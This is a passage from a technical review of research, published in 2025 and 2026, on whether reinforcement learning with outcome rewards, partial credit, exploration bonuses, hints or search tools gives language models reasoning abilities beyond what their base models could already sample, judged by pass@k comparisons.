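On harder problems, power sampling no longer matches reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tested power sampling on the 2024 and 2025 problems, where it did not consistently beat always choosing the most probable token, and more of its answers ended in repetition or without a result. The solutions to which a base model assigns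 the highest probability are often correct on easy problems but often wrong on hard ones, so a method that relies only on the model's confidence lacks the information GRPO gets from the reward about which answers to prefer.

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's first choice of token whenever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90% of GRPO's gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut the score to 4.5%. The gain evidently depends on making particular choices at the right points in an answer.

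| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model at 256 attempts, so the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in 2025 also holds for this newer model. But the mixed model solved 6 percentage points more problems than the trained one, which suggests that a model can make the useful choices GRPO taught without the loss of variety GRPO caused. The mixed model's lead over the base model is about as large but could be due to chance.

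### Reinforcement learning before or after fine-tuning

The narrowing may also depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, by Rachit Bansal, Clara Mohri, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard, tests this on a model whose full training history is known. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. Starting from each checkpoint, they compared GRPO alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO on the same questions.

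The training questions resembled those in GSM8K, and fine-tuning used one worked solution per question. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone beat fine-tuning alone on pass@1 and matched fine-tuning followed by GRPO, without using any worked solutions.

In the two-stage recipe, fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept rising. When GRPO started directly from the checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so GRPO only refined them. They conclude that narrowing results largely from the earlier fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

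Much of the difference between the two routes is in which stage gets credit for the model's wider range. In the two-stage recipe, the before-and-after comparison for reinforcement learning starts after fine-tuning, when the model has already gained that range. From 10 billion tokens on, both routes ended with a similar pass@32, so the slight fall during GRPO doesn't mean that the two-stage model could solve fewer problems than the original checkpoint.

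There are also reasons to doubt that direct reinforcement learning widens a model's range at larger k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and the lead they found might disappear with more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which also used GRPO without fine-tuning, the trained model was almost 9 points ahead at 64 attempts, but its lead had disappeared by 256. Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints also needed eight solved examples in the prompt to answer in a usable form, while the trained models needed none, so some of the gain at 32 attempts may come from learning the format.

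An earlier fine-tuning stage also cannot be the only cause of narrowing, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models did not have one. Their base models' pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect to fine-tuning, but Qwen's corpus is undisclosed, so this is unconfirmed. Qwen2.5-7B also solved 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts before any further training, whereas the early Harvard checkpoints had far more left to learn.

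Direct reinforcement learning had limits even in the Harvard experiments. For checkpoints with less than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, results varied so much between runs that the team trained four versions and reported the best. In one unsuccessful run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, pass@32 fell. On the harder MATH problems, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* reports gains of 5 to 10 percentage points from GRPO alone, but GRPO never matched fine-tuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed that gap, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

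More varied demonstrations also reversed one of the results on easier problems. When the team fine-tuned on about 23 solutions per question instead of one, fine-tuning alone gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than GRPO, with or without fine-tuning first. The varied solutions apparently widened the model's range more than its own exploration did. Among the recipes with one solution per question, a mixed method that averages updates from both kinds of training at every step gave the highest pass@32, but its pass@1 was somewhat lower.

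Results from the two-stage recipe alone therefore measure what reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations, which may be less than it could have added to the base model. This applies to Yue and colleagues' programming tests, which began with fine-tuned models, and to all four reinforcement-learning results in MATH-Beyond, whose starting models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It applies only partly to LittleLearner, where fine-tuning also came first and may have already produced some of the gain GRPO could have made on elementary problems. GRPO added little at higher grades, but not because fine-tuning had already taught advanced solutions, since it included none.

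## Longer training, guided exploration and tools

A model learns nothing directly from an outcome reward on a problem it never solves. Researchers have tried to help models solve such problems by training them for longer, giving credit for partly correct work, rewarding unusual answers, showing them part of a solution, or letting them look things up. What a model can learn from each method depends largely on where the missing information comes from.

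### Training for longer

The only outside information a model gets from longer training is more feedback on whether its answers are right. Longer training can still enable the model to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, if what it learns from other problems carries over.

ProRL, a method that NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025, starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model's answers varied. One of them periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, so the KL penalty no longer pulls the model back toward its starting point. ProRL raised the average accuracy of a single attempt across five mathematics tests from 54.5% to 65.4%, according to Wu and colleagues. Its developers also claimed that the trained model could solve problems that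 the starting model could not. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes their evidence as showing sustained gains on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this claim with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and up to 2,048 per question on science, programming, language and general facts. Of 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Chance can cause both gains and losses, but it is unlikely to cause more than three times as many losses as gains, so ProRL could probably no longer find some answers that the starting model could.

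Results vary widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved at least once, with the starting model followed by ProRL's first version.

| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% / 18% | 6% / 98% | 48% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192) |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% / 88% | 4% / 100% | 41% / 100% | 90% / 100% (4,096) |
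| Boxnet | 2% / 10% | 10% / 24% | 25% / 37% | 35% / 49% (16,384) |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 68% / 86% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 88% (1,024) |

On the dice puzzles, ProRL only made success more frequent. On boxnet, its lead over the starting model grew from about 7 points to 15 with more attempts, which is good evidence that it could solve puzzles beyond the starting model's effective support. On the family relationship puzzles, it could no longer solve some that the starting model could.

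Part of ProRL's original advantage on such puzzles may have come from formatting. ProRL had trained on puzzles from this collection and usually followed the required format, whereas the starting model might write a correct palindrome with spaces between the letters and get no credit. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, which made their comparison fairer to the starting model.

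More training steps can also reduce what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, it rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through training, then fell to 66.7% by the end.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracked 147 problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in 64 attempts each. During ordinary GRPO, pass@8 on these problems rose to about 24% within 400 steps, so training on other problems had made some of them solvable. Pass@8 then levelled off, and after 1,200 steps the model still failed every attempt at more than three quarters of the problems.

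Longer training seems to work better when the problems form a regular progression. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on generated logic problems and found that the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of proof depth. The exponent ranged from 1.05 to 2.60, depending on how expressive the logic was. Doubling the depth therefore required about 2 to 6 times as many steps, which is far slower growth than the exponential worst case of the base-model barrier. The relationship may not hold beyond the depths tested.

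Developers can also spend the extra computation on sampling more answers per question, as *BroRL* (2025) does. Unsampled answers contribute a term to the update that can work against learning, and *BroRL* proves that sampling more answers weakens this term. This makes training more stable.

### Partial credit and related tasks

A checker can supply more information if it grades partly correct work. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a set of generated programming problems. Some use an invented programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the next instruction. Another adds a colour to the end. In the main experiment, a program had to accept only tapes that contained a given sequence, such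 as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. If one program passes 15 of 20 tests and another passes 10, they earn 0.75 and 0.5, so GRPO can reinforce the first over the second even though both are wrong. Progress stopped after about 100 training steps, and the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program.

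At that point they switched to an outcome reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. With 48 problems per step and 16 answers to each, the model wrote about 346,000 programs during the plateau. Even a success rate of 0.1% would have given it about 350 correct programs to learn from, so the outcome reward now had some effect. Partial credit had apparently made correct programs just frequent enough for ordinary GRPO to work.

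This is one of the clearest cases of reinforcement learning producing solutions that a model could not find beforehand. But the prompt explained every instruction and included an example program, so the model did not have to discover the elementary operations. It learned to combine those operations into a strategy that worked for the whole family of puzzles. The tests supplied the missing information by showing which programs were closer to being right.

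Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. After training on basic puzzles, one version of the model practised recognising patterns in tapes, and another practised treating colours as digits and comparing numbers. Although the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult, the first version went on to master the original puzzles while the second stayed at a low success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh's easy graph puzzles likewise helped only when they required the same procedure as the hard ones.

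Partial credit failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. A program can earn a high partial score without being close to correct. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes all the tests where it should accept, but it contains none of the solution.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on basic problems that each involved one skill, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two, compared with almost none before. It solved fewer than 10% of the hard versions of the original problems, and almost none of the problems that required a different kind of approach, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

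### Bonuses for unusual answers

If partial credit isn't available, a developer can at least discourage the model from trying the same wrong approach repeatedly. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, give a bonus to answers that differ from the others in their group. They average the network's last-layer activity over an answer's tokens and compress the result into a list of numbers h. With k answers in the group, the bonus is proportional to

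hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_k h_kᵀ.

The matrix Σ records which directions the group's answers already cover, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose each list has two numbers and λ is 1. If 15 answers have h = (1, 0) and one has h = (0, 1), each of the 15 gets 1/16 and the unusual one gets 1/2. Even when all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards now differ, and GRPO makes the unusual approach more likely.

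The bonus uses distinctions the model already makes internally to spread its attempts over different approaches. It contains no information about which answer is correct, so the checker still has to identify correct answers.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the bonus. On AIME 2024, the version with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the version without it did with 256. The bonus also prevented the usual drop below the starting model when many attempts are allowed, and the trained model's answers were less typical of the starting model. AIME has only 30 problems, so this is better evidence that the bonus preserves variety than that it adds new solutions.

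In a test without training, they used the same measure to select varied answers from a large pool. Stronger models benefited most, while a 0.5-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than with random selection. A weak model may be unable to tell promising new approaches from nonsense, so this kind of exploration also depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Part of a solution in the prompt

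Developers can provide the missing information more directly by putting part of a correct solution in the prompt during training. *POPE* (2026) uses the beginning of a reference solution, just long enough for the base model to complete it correctly once. Half of the training problems include such a beginning. The model receives rewards only for text it writes itself, so it doesn't learn to imitate the reference solution token by token. It gradually learned to solve, without help, problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unsolved.

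A plausible reason for this transfer is that practice from the middle of a solution teaches the model how to finish. If the model later reaches a similar point by itself, it can complete the answer and earn a reward for the whole solution. For LittleLearner, the first lines of a solved Grade 8 equation might serve as the starting point for practice, provided it could carry out the remaining steps.

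*Unlocking the Unsolvable* measured how much help its 147 problems required.

| Amount of teacher guidance (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

These scores show that guidance can produce correct answers for GRPO to reinforce, but the guidance was in the prompt, so the model may not have learned to answer correctly without it.

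If a hint gave away the answer, the model would earn rewards without learning a method. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write hints, which are used only when every answer in a group is wrong. The hint writer receives the question, a failed attempt and a reference solution. Its reward depends on whether the hint leads to some correct answers and whether those successes are likely to transfer to the question without the hint.

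*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives the model guidance on a small number of training problems near the limit of what it can solve, then continues with reinforcement learning. This method improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did, so the benefit extended beyond the first attempt.

The most sceptical evidence comes from *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which points out that earlier work on guidance reports the model's final score but not whether the model learned the content of the guidance. The study held out 87 physics problems that the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts. No form of guidance clearly scored higher on these problems than ordinary reinforcement learning.

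Guidance did help on problems from the training set. One test used 160 problems that the ordinary run had not solved in its first 30 steps. Giving the model a well-chosen question, without its answer, raised the share of problems it solved at least partly within eight attempts from 6.2% to 17.5%. Giving it the correct set-up of the problem raised the share to 35.0%. Evidently, part of the model's difficulty was identifying what to work out first. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning eventually raised pass@8 on the same problems from 5.6% to 34.4%, so the model could learn to solve many of them without guidance.

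The failure on the 87 new problems may overstate the weakness of guidance. Most of those problems originally came with figures, which the model did not see, and some may have been unsolvable without them. Competition mathematics may also reuse the same techniques more often than these physics problems do, which would make what a model learns from one solution more useful on other problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* did not test this.

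### Agents that gather information

A model with tools can obtain facts that are in neither its weights nor its prompt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it has to search for the film first and then for the director. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help, because the second search depends on the result of the first.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of tool use. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs, one with SFT on expert demonstrations and the other with GRPO and an outcome reward. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts,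 with up to five searches per attempt for the last two kinds of question.

| Questions | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With a single attempt on the dependent searches, the starting model scored 36.3% and the GRPO model 33.5%. The GRPO model moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead kept growing through 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, because merely amplifying existing abilities should produce a lead that shrinks with more attempts.

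The numbers are too small to support this firmly. On the dependent searches, GRPO gained five questions and lost one. On mathematics, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three, so a few results evidently change by chance. If the six changes on the dependent searches were random, GRPO would gain at least five questions 11% of the time. The comparison with SFT is stronger, since the GRPO model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved only one that the GRPO model missed. But SFT had reduced the variety of the agent's searches, from about 40 different sequences per question to 15, so part of this difference is damage from SFT.

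Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift in probability towards strategies the starting model already used. Neither the starting model nor the GRPO model benefited much from more than two rounds of searching. GRPO apparently made the agent better at turning the results of two searches into a correct answer.

*KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, reports larger gains from training GLM 4.5 Air to search collections of documents. The model explored the documents to write its own training questions, which the team filtered before using them for reinforcement learning. One test required writing biomedical reports, which were graded from 0 to 1 by how many of the expected facts they contained. The trained model's average best score from two attempts was higher than the starting model's from 16. The team describes this as solving in two attempts problems that the starting model can't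 solve in 16, but more complete reports could raise the average even if there were no questions the starting model always failed.

The team also looked at individual questions about finding a person or thing that fits several clues. The starting model had failed some of these in all 16 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 37.2% of those at least some of the time, although the team had left them out of the training. The trained model also still solved, at least some of the time, every question that the starting model had always solved.

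Sixteen failed attempts are too few to show that the model was unable to answer a question. If all n independent attempts fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row. As with MATH-Beyond, a second batch of attempts by the starting model would show how much of the 37.2% would have appeared without training. Sixteen attempts can greatly understate what a model can solve. ProRL's starting model solved only 6% of the dice puzzles in 16 attempts but all of them in 8,192.

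Some of KARL's gain also came from finishing more attempts within the step limit. The starting model often used all 200 permitted steps on these questions without reaching an answer. The typical attempt took 20 steps instead of 50 in the data for the second round of training, which the improved model generated.

When an agent's record of its searches grows too long, the model has to summarise it. A further experiment tested the trained model's searching and summarising separately. Accuracy rose from 44% to 54% when the trained model wrote the summaries and the starting model searched, but only to 46% when they swapped roles. The new facts came from the documents, but reinforcement learning had taught the model to keep the useful ones.

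### What should get the credit?

Li and Liu argue in their May 2026 paper that new capabilities should be credited to search, interaction or new information coupled to the reward, rather than to reinforcement learning as such. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against high entropy. In their version, post-training minimises

average energy of the answers + β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

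where q is the trained model and p₀ the base model. An answer has low energy if the demonstrations or the reward favour it. With a reward, the solution is the same reweighting of the base model that GRPO's KL penalty favours.

Suppose the base model gives a common answer b 1,000 times as often as a rare answer a, but only a earns the reward of 1. Then a becomes more likely than b once 1/β exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. Reducing β slightly around this point can make the model switch abruptly from the wrong answer to the right one, though the training has only reweighted answers the base model could already give.

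Li and Liu distinguish four cases. In the first, the base model produces the target behaviour reliably. In the second, it produces the behaviour rarely, but often enough to find by sampling. They call both cases elicitation, which this report calls amplification. In the third, the behaviour requires intermediate steps that the model is unlikely to produce, and training has to change how the model generates its attempts, for instance by saving promising partial solutions, rewarding useful steps or using tools. In the fourth, the base model has no access to the behaviour and needs new information or a different learning process.

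They accept that reinforcement learning can help create a capability. But a reward only selects among candidates, so if a search program finds a solution and the reward then reinforces it, they credit the new capability to the search and the reward together. By the same reasoning, SFT on solutions found by search could also create a capability.

One can object that this combination is simply reinforcement learning, since an agent learns by acting, observing the result and changing how it acts next. Exploration and interaction are therefore part of the method, and only reweighting remains if the definition leaves exploration out. Tuyls and colleagues describe the promise of reinforcement learning as discovery through "closed-loop trial and error", and point out that earlier systems for games and robotics learned complex behaviour without any pretraining. Those systems had no base model whose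 answers they could amplify.

DELTA supports part of each position. The same algorithm failed with an outcome reward and succeeded after a period of partial credit, so the use of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself explain the difference. But nearly all of the rise to 100% came in the second phase, when the model sampled its own answers and received only a right-or-wrong reward for each. Li and Liu's formula also assumes a fixed starting point, so it leaves out the long series of small steps that defenders of the creation view rely on.

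The disagreement is largely about how to assign credit, but Li and Liu's distinction is useful for designing experiments. Zhai and colleagues gave the starting model and the trained model the same search tool and documents, so access to information can't by itself explain any difference between them. Comparing a trained agent that has tools with a base model that lacks them would not show whether the training or the tools caused the difference.

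### What new mathematical proofs show

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Nobody had found the proof before, so the result shows that a language model can produce a solution that was not in its training corpus.

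The amplification view claims instead that reinforcement learning finds only what the base model could already have sampled. A proof can be new even if every technique in it is familiar, and a base model trained on those techniques might have produced it with very small probability. Reinforcement learning might then have made the necessary steps more reliable, taught the model to combine them in a new way, or helped it carry a long argument through to the end, and the finished proof would look the same in each case.

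OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so outsiders can't measure the model's exposure to the relevant mathematics either. To find out which training stage mattered, researchers would need versions of the model from before and after each stage. They could give every version the same tools and computation on many problems that were unsolved when the training data was collected, and record both failures and successes. If only the version after reinforcement learning solved a substantial number, even when the earlier versions had far more attempts, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had extended what the model could do.
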